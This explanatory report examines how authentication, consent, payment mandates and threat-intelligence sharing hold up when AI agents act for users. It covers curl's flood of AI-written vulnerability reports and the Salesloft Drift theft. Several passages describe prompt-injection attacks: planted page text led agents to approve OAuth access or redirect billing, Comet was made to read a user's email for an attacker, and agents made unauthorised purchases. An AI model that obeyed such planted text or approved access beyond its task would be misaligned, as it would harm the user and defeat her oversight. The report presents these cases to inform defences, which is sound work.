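In Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal, the service makes its own record of the request it received instead of trusting the agent's account. An independent auditing service can sign the records and register them in a public append-only log, much as Certificate Transparency does for website certificates. Once the records are registered, a company could not quietly change them after a complaint. The records are for establishing afterwards what happened, and using them to block a purchase in progress is outside the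 proposal's scope.

The IETF has been cautious about taking this on. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session in May 2026 to consider forming a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but AUDIT got a "birds of a feather" session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a topic has enough support. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and allotted 15 minutes to uses for consumers, cloud computing and recorded conversations, and 30 minutes to an open discussion of what a working group should cover. Under the charter proposed in May, the group would define the format of the records but not decide what companies must record or how long they must keep it.

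Their design leaves a gap in the woman's case. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it does not help if a service refuses to record what happened. It also does not help if all the operators collude. An airline that profits from business-class fares has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself, so a customer might need a law or a contract to get the record.

Good records would also expose her, because they would include her original request. A shared trace number would also let companies connect her activity across their services. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of a conversation and replacing the list of earlier agents with an opaque code when a job passes to another organisation. The airline would then learn less about her, but an investigator would need the agency's cooperation to find out which agents the code stood for.

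## Whether consent screens and human checks still prove a human decision

An audit trail like the one Kühlewind and Birkholz propose begins with what the user approved. On the web, people usually give approval through a small physical act, such as clicking a button, solving a puzzle, typing a code or touching a sensor. Designers took these acts as evidence of a human decision because only people could perform them for a long time. An agent that can read the screen and move the pointer can now perform most of them.

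### What each check shows

A solved CAPTCHA is now poor evidence that a visitor is human. These puzzles, such as dragging a jigsaw piece into place, are meant to be easy for people and hard for software, and websites put them in front of actions that attract bots, like opening an account. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025), people solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every agent did far worse. *AgentBay* (December 2025) reported that an agent system failed 36% of its attempts. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, but only 79% when the page also contained distracting material and 62% of the harder versions. The three tests used different puzzles, so their scores do not form a single trend.

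Websites can also check how a visitor solves the puzzle. When Song and colleagues rejected correct answers that the recorded clicks and drags did not support, Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24% on the same eight kinds of puzzle. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. The puzzles were simulations, and developers have released stronger models since.

Even a CAPTCHA that no agent could solve would show only that some person had solved it. That person might not be the user, since spammers have long paid people to solve CAPTCHAs in bulk. A user booking a flight through an agent could also solve one without knowing which flight the agent had chosen.

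A one-time code shows that whoever typed it could read the customer's messages. An agent connected to her email can also read those messages, and Brave's researchers got the Comet browser to do so for an attacker.

Passkeys are better evidence of a human decision. When the woman logs in with one, the airline sends a random number, and her device signs it together with the site's identity and a set of flags. The "user presence" flag means that somebody made a physical gesture, typically touching a sensor, which an agent confined to a browser tab cannot do. The "user verification" flag means that the device also checked who it was by fingerprint, face or PIN.

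A site that accepts a passkey has to trust the device to correctly set the two flags that record whether a user was present and whether the device verified them. Passkeys can be stored in software such as a password manager, and browser makers give developers a virtual device for testing that sets both flags with nobody there. A site can ask for a signed statement of the device's model, but passkeys that sync between devices usually don't supply one.

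A more basic limit is that the signature doesn't cover what the user thought she was approving. If the agent asks her to touch the sensor so that it can continue, her touch logs the agent in, and it can then use the session cookie for any purchase. For payments, a W3C specification called Secure Payment Confirmation addresses this by having the browser display the amount and the payee and the device sign both. The FIDO Alliance develops the passkey standards, and its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes work on distinguishing actions that users start from those that agents start.

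OAuth's consent screen relies on the user clicking "Approve" herself. An agent running outside her browser takes no part in this step, but one operating a browser where she is already logged in can click the button itself. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Text on a page the agent was reading led it to approve another program's access to the account, or to send the account's billing events to an outside address, though the user had asked for neither. The attack worked in all 73 runs. When Hossen told Haiku that only the user's task could authorise such access, 7 of 10 consent attacks still worked.

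Hossen then gave the service a list of what the user's task permitted, fixed before the agent started. The service refused all 70 attacks and accepted all 73 requests that a task had named. This strongly supports checking at the service, but Hossen wrote the lists himself, and in practice somebody would have to derive them from what the user said. His test service also didn't ask for a new login. A real one could demand a fresh passkey check before it granted access, which would bring the woman back to the screen, and the protection would then depend on whether she read it.

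### Whether people read what they approve

The argument for asking the user to approve her agent's actions is that she knows what she wants, and an attacker who has misled the agent still has to mislead her. Hu and Rong would require human oversight for safety-critical actions, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. But South (2025) argued in the OpenID Foundation's paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that a person with dozens of agents could face thousands of decisions a day and would start approving them by reflex.

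South offered no measurements, but some now exist, mostly from programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates do not prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them.

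In an experiment run for Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, once per session, replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk.

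Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the overreaching ones. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group let through about 60% of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

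So fewer prompts did not make people more careful, although Yan compared whole designs and cannot tell which feature made the difference. Both groups did much better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts were few and described everyday actions, and more than a third of the actions were bad, which may have kept people alert.

Many users switch approval prompts off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the share at over 40% for users with 750 sessions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt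 showed a command but not its effect. An agent may also be wrong to treat repeated approvals as permission to do more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Whether an approval prompt gives a person a real chance to decide depends on what it asks and how often prompts appear. A prompt that reads "Buy a non-refundable ticket arriving in Denver on 13 March for $390?" gives the user a fair chance to catch a mistake, but a fiftieth request to open a web page does not. It is hard to decide which actions should require approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that splitting a payment into smaller ones got past the approval rules every time in its tests, unless the system also limited the total.

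Developers are also delegating approvals to software. Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, Anthropic found that the reviewer missed 17%. Usually it had identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. A website's operator cannot tell whether a click came from a person, an agent, or an agent whose action a second model had approved.

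### What the user signs under AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click with a mandate, a signed statement of what the user agreed to. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop payment specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a similar proposal by Mastercard.

Each purchase needs two mandates, which the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping protocol, can carry. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) explains that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. The user approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires to run on ordinary code, without a language model. If the woman is available to approve the flight, the purchase goes as follows.

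1. Her agent puts together an order with the airline, and the airline signs it.
2. The agent passes the order to the trusted surface, which displays it to her.
3. She confirms it, for example with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the two mandates. The checkout mandate contains the airline's signed order. The payment mandate names the payee, the amount and the card, and includes a hash of the order.
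4. The agent sends the payment mandate to her credential provider, the company that supplies her card details. The provider checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the airline. The airline checks the signature and confirms that the order she approved matches its own.
6. The airline's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same order and takes the money. The airline and the processor each return a signed receipt.

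If she will be away, she instead signs "open" mandates, which contain her conditions and the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final order with its own secret key and sends the open and final mandates together, so the airline and the credential provider can check the order against her conditions. If the airline is unsure, it can require her to come back and approve the order herself.

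In one variant of AP2, the signing key belongs to the company that provides the agent. The signature then shows only that the company vouches for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence if the user later disputes the purchase with that company.

### What a signed limit of $400 stops

Suppose she signs an open mandate with a maximum of $400 and goes to work.

| What the agent tries to buy | Does the $400 limit stop it? | What else could stop it |
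|---|---|---|
| A $640 fare | Yes | |
| A $390 fare on the wrong date | No | A list of acceptable flights in the mandate |
| A $390 fare from a fraudulent site | No | A list of allowed merchants |
| Two $390 fares from different airlines | No | A credential provider that refuses to use the mandate twice |
| A $3,900 fare, after the agent drafted the limit as $4,000 | No | The woman, if she notices before she signs |

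AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines conditions for the amount, the merchant and the items, among others. Its "execution date" condition covers the date of the payment, not the journey, so the $390 ticket for the wrong day passes every check. The woman could prevent this by listing the identifiers of flights that suit her, but she would then have done much of the searching herself. AP2 also lets others define new conditions, so the travel industry could add one for travel dates.

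AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it learns that a merchant or provider has rejected the previous one. An agent that has followed a planted instruction might ignore this rule and make a second purchase, which only the credential provider is well placed to detect.

The documentation defines the maximum in cents, so $400 is 40000, but one of its examples appears to give the figure in dollars. A program that read 40000 as dollars would accept fares of up to $40,000.

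AP2's conditions are closer to OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests than to Hardt's plain-language missions, since ordinary software can check them.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, mainly helps merchants identify which agent is calling. The agent signs its web requests by the same general method as Web Bot Auth, but the merchant looks up the agent's key in a directory that Visa runs. A label in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay, and the agent can attach signed information about the customer and the card.

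This would help the airline turn away impostors and recognise a returning customer. It alone would not stop the $640 fare, because the signature contains no spending limit set by the woman. Visa handles spending controls separately, through the card tokens it issues for agents. A merchant could use Visa's protocol to decide whether to deal with the agent and AP2 to check the order. Visa's directory also makes Visa a gatekeeper, which Web Bot Auth's designers tried to avoid.

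### Proving that a person stands behind an agent

Some services care more about whether a real person is behind an account than about what that person wanted. A company that offers one free trial per customer, for example, doesn't want one person to claim a thousand trials through a thousand agents. Proofs of personhood are meant to show that a real person is behind an account or an agent without revealing who that person is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues make the case for them in *Personhood Credentials* (2024).

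1. An issuer checks that the woman is a real person who has not enrolled before, perhaps by examining her passport or scanning her iris.
2. The issuer puts a signed credential on her phone.
3. When a site asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also sends a code that is always the same for her at that site but different everywhere else. The site can therefore detect a second account, but two sites cannot match their records of her.
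4. To cover her agent, the phone includes the agent's public key in the proof. The site then knows that one unnamed person answers for that agent.

One objection is that people can sell or lend their credentials. A spammer who rented a thousand credentials would look like a thousand people, although renting them would cost more than opening a thousand accounts does now.

The issuer also poses risks, because it decides who counts as a person and may hold data that people can't replace if it is stolen. Authorities made World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman that scans people's irises, stop enrolling people in Kenya in 2023 and in Spain in 2024.

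Identity requirements could also exclude people. South describes a possible two-tier web in which sites admit identified agents and restrict anonymous ones. If sites required proof of personhood, people who lack documents or are unwilling to submit to a scan would lose access to pages that anyone can read today.

These proofs would add little to the flight purchase, because the airline already needs the passenger's name and an agent that has followed a planted instruction still has a valid proof. They are most useful for limiting how much one person can claim, which is a separate problem from establishing what that person decided.

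### Who pays for the wrong ticket

US law protects card customers mainly against unauthorised use. For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act caps the customer's loss at $50 when somebody uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the customer receives no benefit. If a customer gives her software agent a card and tells it to buy a ticket, the bank has a good argument that the agent had authority, even if it picked the wrong date, so she would normally bear the loss. Debit card rules lead to a similar result, because a customer who gives someone her card is generally liable for what that person spends until she tells the bank that person is no longer authorised.

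The $640 fare is more doubtful. She had forbidden it, but the airline could not have known, so a court might find that the agent had apparent authority. It is also unclear how these laws apply to software, since they refer to a "person" who uses the card. The Ninth Circuit called Comet's assistant a tool, not a person, but only for computer-crime law. If courts took the same view of payments, they might treat the agent's purchases as her own. Prompt injection makes the question harder, because the attacker chose the purchase but never used her card.

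Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a bank's record that somebody used a cardholder's card is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment, which would help her if she disputed it.

If the bank accepts that an online purchase was unauthorised, card network rules usually make the merchant return the money. The loss generally moves to the bank if the merchant had the bank authenticate the customer first. An airline therefore has good reason to ask for an AP2 mandate. If the customer signed an order for the wrong date, her signature would be evidence that she had agreed to it, so the mandate could protect the airline at her expense. But an open mandate with a $400 limit would help her if the airline had charged $640. The mandates only supply evidence, and AP2 leaves others to resolve disputes.

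She could also claim against the company that made the agent, though its terms of service may limit what it owes her. For a flight, cancelling may be quicker. US rules generally let a customer who books directly with an airline at least a week before departure cancel within 24 hours without charge, so she may lose nothing if she checks the ticket that evening.

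## Whether organisations can still rely on shared threat intelligence

If the woman's agent bought her ticket from a fraudulent fare site, her bank may return the money, but the site will keep cheating other travellers until somebody warns them. Browser makers, banks and the companies that run agents could block the site, but few would find it on their own, so they depend on warnings from one another. They therefore also depend on the last of the five trust assumptions, that those who share warnings are known and accountable.

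Some warnings describe an attack, for example by giving the address of that fare site, and others describe a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. Most of the evidence about how AI affects this system comes from reports of software flaws, because open-source projects handle many of those reports in public.

### How a warning about an attack travels

Suppose an analyst at the woman's bank traces several complaints to a site at cheap-fares.example. The analyst records it as an indicator, which is a description of something that suggests an attack, such as a domain name, a server's address or the hash of a malicious file. Many organisations write indicators in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format that software can read. A simplified one might be:

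```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--the-womans-bank",
  "name": "Fake airline fare site",
  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'cheap-fares.example']",
  "valid_from": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-31T09:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 85,
  "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--tlp-green"]
}
```

Another company's firewall can compare the pattern with the sites its staff visit and block any match. The confidence figure, out of 100, is the bank's own estimate. The "created_by_ref" field names the bank, but anybody could type that name, so recipients need another way to verify who wrote the indicator.

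Organisations usually exchange STIX files using a protocol called TAXII. The bank logs in to a TAXII server over HTTPS and adds the indicator to a collection. Other members' programs log in and download everything added since their last visit. Those members trust the server's operator to admit only genuine members and the bank to have examined the site properly.

MISP, a free platform for sharing threat intelligence, has no central server. Each organisation runs its own, and the servers copy warnings to one another. Contributors can mark an item as reliable enough for automatic blocking or as background for analysts, and recipients can report false alarms. MISP also flags indicators that match lists of well-known legitimate sites. But a warning may reach a company through several servers whose owners never checked it. If an AI agent reads the feed, the text fields can also carry a prompt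 injection.

### Sharing groups and the Traffic Light Protocol

Groups that share threat intelligence decide who may contribute. In the United States, many industries have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks, for example, use theirs to warn each other. A group typically confirms that an applicant is the organisation it claims to be, asks it to sign an agreement and gives accounts to named employees. FIRST, an international association of security teams, also asks existing members to sponsor a newcomer.

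This vetting establishes who a member is and gives the group someone to question or expel after a bad warning, but it does not ensure that each warning is right. An attacker who steals a member's login can still post under that member's name.

Members must also trust one another with secrets, because a warning may reveal that criminals broke into the company that sent it. The sender therefore labels the warning using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains.

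| Label | Who may receive the warning |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals the sender addressed |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Traffic Light Protocol labels rely on recipients to follow them, as no software enforces them. An analyst who pastes a warning marked AMBER into a hosted AI assistant has sent it to the assistant's operator, which may not be among the colleagues and clients allowed to see it. The woman's agent exposed her friend's Signal messages in much the same way.

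### How a software flaw gets a number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw one identifier, so that people can tell they are discussing the same flaw. The identifier does not show that the flaw is dangerous. Several hundred organisations are allowed to assign identifiers, usually for their own products, and others trust them to judge whether a flaw is real and to describe it correctly.

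People who find a security flaw usually keep it secret until there is a fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The project behind curl, a free program and library for transferring data over internet protocols, documents this practice well. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. His *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes the procedure as it worked then.

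1. The finder submits a report through HackerOne, a website for this purpose. Only the finder and curl's security team can read it.
2. The team, then seven experienced maintainers, tries to reproduce the problem. It dismisses most reports and moves ordinary bugs to a public list. This can take hours or days.
3. If the flaw is a real vulnerability, the team and the finder agree on its severity (low, medium, high or critical) and work out a patch.
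4. The project releases the corrected version and publishes the CVE.

The maintainers trust the finder to keep the vulnerability quiet, and the finder trusts them to act on it. Many finders also set a deadline for publishing in case the maintainers don't act. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, notes that Anthropic's policy refers to publishing after 90 days, or 45 days after a patch, with several exceptions.

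### The legal basis in the United States

A company that shares a warning might worry that a customer will sue or that regulators will treat cooperating with competitors as an antitrust violation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from such liability when they share indicators with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

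The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The current extension runs until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

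The uncertainty has apparently done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a threat-sharing group for companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that had not yet started sharing. He also wants Congress to add definitions for AI, including for threats such as distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a model on a competitor's outputs. The Act reduces the legal risk of sharing warnings but does not ensure that they are accurate.

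### Faster sharing or stricter vetting

The case for automatic sharing is that attackers who use AI act faster than any committee can review a warning. A criminal may abandon a fraudulent domain after a day, so a warning the next day would come too late. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, quoted in The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026), argues that pooled data lets companies defend themselves before an attacker reaches them.

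In six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 possible software vulnerabilities, but people could review only about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company therefore started OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed reports directly to projects that opt in. If Anthropic's models can find these flaws, criminals with comparable tools presumably can too, so keeping the flaws secret protects users for less time.

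Automatic exchange can pass on warnings quickly, but it still depends on participants to supply them. The US government has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a service based on STIX and TAXII, since 2016. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators it shared had fallen by 93% in two years, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

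Those who want stricter vetting point out that AI can write a detailed, well-formatted warning with almost no effort, while a person may still need a day to find out whether it is true. Readers once took careful writing as a sign that somebody had investigated the threat. Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe reports that are easy to generate and hard to process.

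### Whether experts can recognise a false warning

*Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment, which is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on genuine threat reports and had it write false ones. Ten security professionals judged a mixture of both and accepted about 78% of the false reports, roughly the same share as for the genuine ones. The researchers also fed false reports to a program that turns such texts into a database of facts, and the database then gave wrong answers.

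The professionals saw only short texts, whereas in a sharing group they would also have known who sent a report and could have asked for evidence. The experiment therefore shows that experts cannot tell from a warning's style whether it is true, and they are even less likely to be able to now that models write much better than GPT-2. It did not measure how often a vetted group would act on a false warning.

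Experts judge reports better when they can test them. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, across 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was invalid. However, OSS Scanner was meant to find real flaws, whereas Ranade and colleagues' model generated fake reports.

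False warnings can also spread because defenders copy one another. In a demonstration it described in 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky made 20 harmless files and marked ten as malicious in its own product. It uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a website that shows which antivirus programs flag a file. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies' products were flagging the ten files Kaspersky had marked. A recipient who saw 15 companies agree would have had good reason to believe them, although 14 had apparently relied on the first.

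An attacker could poison a threat intelligence feed by reporting an airline's real domain as fraudulent. If enough companies blocked the domain automatically, the attacker could stop the airline's sales without attacking the airline itself.

### The flood of false reports at curl

In 2025, curl received many AI-written reports that looked like careful research but described vulnerabilities that did not exist. One example in Stenberg's slides was about a nonexistent function and included a made-up crash and debugging session. Because curl paid rewards for vulnerabilities, someone who understood nothing about the code could submit such a report in the hope of earning money.

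The share of vulnerability reports to curl that turned out to be real fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to the Russian news report *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, still knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. But the team had to read the bad reports to find the good ones, and it stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

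The following example uses invented numbers to show why a flood of false reports does so much harm. A filter passes 90% of genuine reports and 10% of false ones. If G is the number of genuine reports and F the number of false ones, the share of passing reports that are genuine is

0.9G / (0.9G + 0.1F)

| | 1,000 reports | 20,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports received | 50 | 50 |
| Genuine reports that pass | 45 | 45 |
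| False reports that pass | 95 | 1,995 |
| Genuine share of what passes | 32% | 2% |

The filter is equally good in both columns, and only the number of false reports has changed. If each report that passes takes an hour to check, checking them goes from 140 hours to 2,040, about a year's work for one person. To get back to 32%, the filter would have to reject about 99.5% of false reports instead of 90%.

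A second filter of the same quality would raise the 2% to about 17%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Kaspersky's demonstration showed that two companies that copy from the same source do not provide two independent checks.

### What changed when the tools improved

The fabricated reports had almost disappeared by spring. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, that nearly all involved AI, and that the confirmed share had recovered to 15% or 16%. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who sent in anything that might earn money. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when he polled other developers, those of more than 25 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. The poll was informal, but the agreement suggests that the tools had improved.

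Accurate reports also take time to read, and curl's maintainers were soon struggling more than before. In September 2025 they got three or four reports a week. In July 2026 they took no vulnerability reports, to give themselves a rest. For several days in October 2026 they got about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

On 26 October, curl began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that this lets outsiders help assess and fix the flaws, but gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. Reports of serious flaws stay private. Stenberg would have liked to dismiss the low-severity ones, but if curl refuses a CVE number for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and somebody else will assign one. Volunteers therefore have to process trivial flaws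 as well as important ones.

In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The mistaken report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. A maintainer who accepted the patch without checking it would have made curl less secure.

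Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, so a filter that removed false statements would hardly have reduced the curl team's work. AI now finds faults in curl reliably but often misjudges whether they matter. Many of these faults arise only when somebody combines options in a way no real application would. The team had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so a year earlier it might have confirmed more of the reports as vulnerabilities.

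### The surge in recorded flaws

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs published by other organisations in 2026 up to 9 November, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. The count measures how many flaws people found and recorded. Many of these flaws had been there for years, so the increase does not show that software got worse.

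In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Anthropic's Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software. VulnCheck attributes only 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5%. But Anthropic publishes figures for each stage between finding an open-source flaw and fixing it, which few others do. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November.

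| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck reports a much lower figure of 217 fixes and contrasts it with the nearly 38,000 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch.

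The comparison with 38,000 is also unfair, since maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. They had patched about 12% of the 5,087 they knew about. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 reported flaws, which suggests that more than half of the 5,087 reports were less than two months old in November. Even so, reports are arriving much faster than patches, and Anthropic says it has confirmed many more flaws that it lacks the capacity to report.

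VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, meaning that the model reported the same bug twice. VulnCheck instead takes more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic waited.

Its doubts about accuracy are better founded. Anthropic's firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the total and gave priority to those that looked serious. The rate also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It is so much higher than curl's 11% because the firms mainly checked whether a flaw was real, while the curl project checked whether it endangered anyone.

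Only two of the 442 CVEs are known to have been used in attacks, which VulnCheck takes as evidence that the findings are of little use to criminals. Successful early fixes could also explain the low number. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but KIberblick runs its own AI scanner. KIberblick checks every finding before reporting it and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it has reported. That supports careful vetting, although KIberblick scans only 15 projects and handles far fewer findings than Anthropic.

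### What the remedies cost newcomers

Someone who reports a flaw can attach an exploit, a small program that triggers it. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted by Pogorelec, said that an engineer with a working exploit can verify the report "right away". This remedy is the fairest to newcomers, because the exploit works or fails regardless of who sent it. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, adds that producing an exploit used to be hard and now takes "just a prompt or two", at least for someone with access to a good model.

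Proof that a flaw can be reproduced doesn't show whether it matters. The 45 reports to curl came with programs to reproduce the flaws, but most described ordinary bugs. Proof is also harder to provide for a fraudulent website, which can show investigators a harmless page and may be gone by the time they look. The bank's best evidence might be its customers' complaints, which it cannot share freely.

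If the bank signed its indicator, recipients could confirm who wrote it even after several MISP servers had copied it, so they could ignore copies and count only independent sources. A small security firm can generate a key as easily as a bank, but recipients have no reason to trust that key until a sharing group vouches for the firm, which may require fees, paperwork and sponsors.

Anthropic uses a related method to show that it has not altered its findings. It publishes a hash of each finding's details while the flaw is still secret. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and compare the two. A match shows that the text has not changed since the hash appeared, but not that the finding is correct. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it first published the hash.

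Maintainers could also read reports from people with good records first. That saves time, but a student who finds a critical flaw on a first attempt would wait behind regular contributors. Sorting by reputation would have done little about the 45 reports to curl, since they came from a well-known company and were mostly accurate. Criminals can also buy or steal an account with a good record.

A limit on volume treats newcomers and regulars alike. In October, curl limited every contributor to two proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI. A similar limit on vulnerability reports would make people choose their most important findings, unless they got around it by opening more accounts. Proofs of personhood could make extra accounts harder to open.

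New projects can also miss out on receiving reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) accepts established projects that can already keep up with serious reports, and brand-new ones do not typically qualify. This spares small teams more reports than they could handle, but it leaves the flaws in their software for someone else to find.

Companies can respond to warnings about attacks in stages, acting quickly at first and checking afterwards. Those that receive the bank's indicator could block cheap-fares.example at once for a day, because the bank is a vetted member and a short block is easy to undo. They could then require independent evidence, or a person's decision, before extending the block. If the bank had named an honest travel agency by mistake, that agency would still lose a day's sales.

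## How AI-run intrusions have used trust between systems

Companies often trust one another's software. A sales team, for example, may connect an outside chat tool to its customer database, which then answers any request that carries the tool's token. In August 2025, human thieves used one such connection to steal from hundreds of firms. That theft is a useful baseline for intrusions in which AI agents did much of the work.

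### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent, to other firms for their websites. Many of those firms had given Drift OAuth tokens for Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

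*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) for Google, describes how thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy customer records from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August, then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other systems. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) gives Google's count of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce accepted the stolen bearer tokens as if Drift had sent them, though its core platform had no flaw. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the thieves' access on 20 August by revoking every Drift token.

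Drift's AI model played no part in this. DPoP would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the secret keys somewhere the intruders couldn't reach.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

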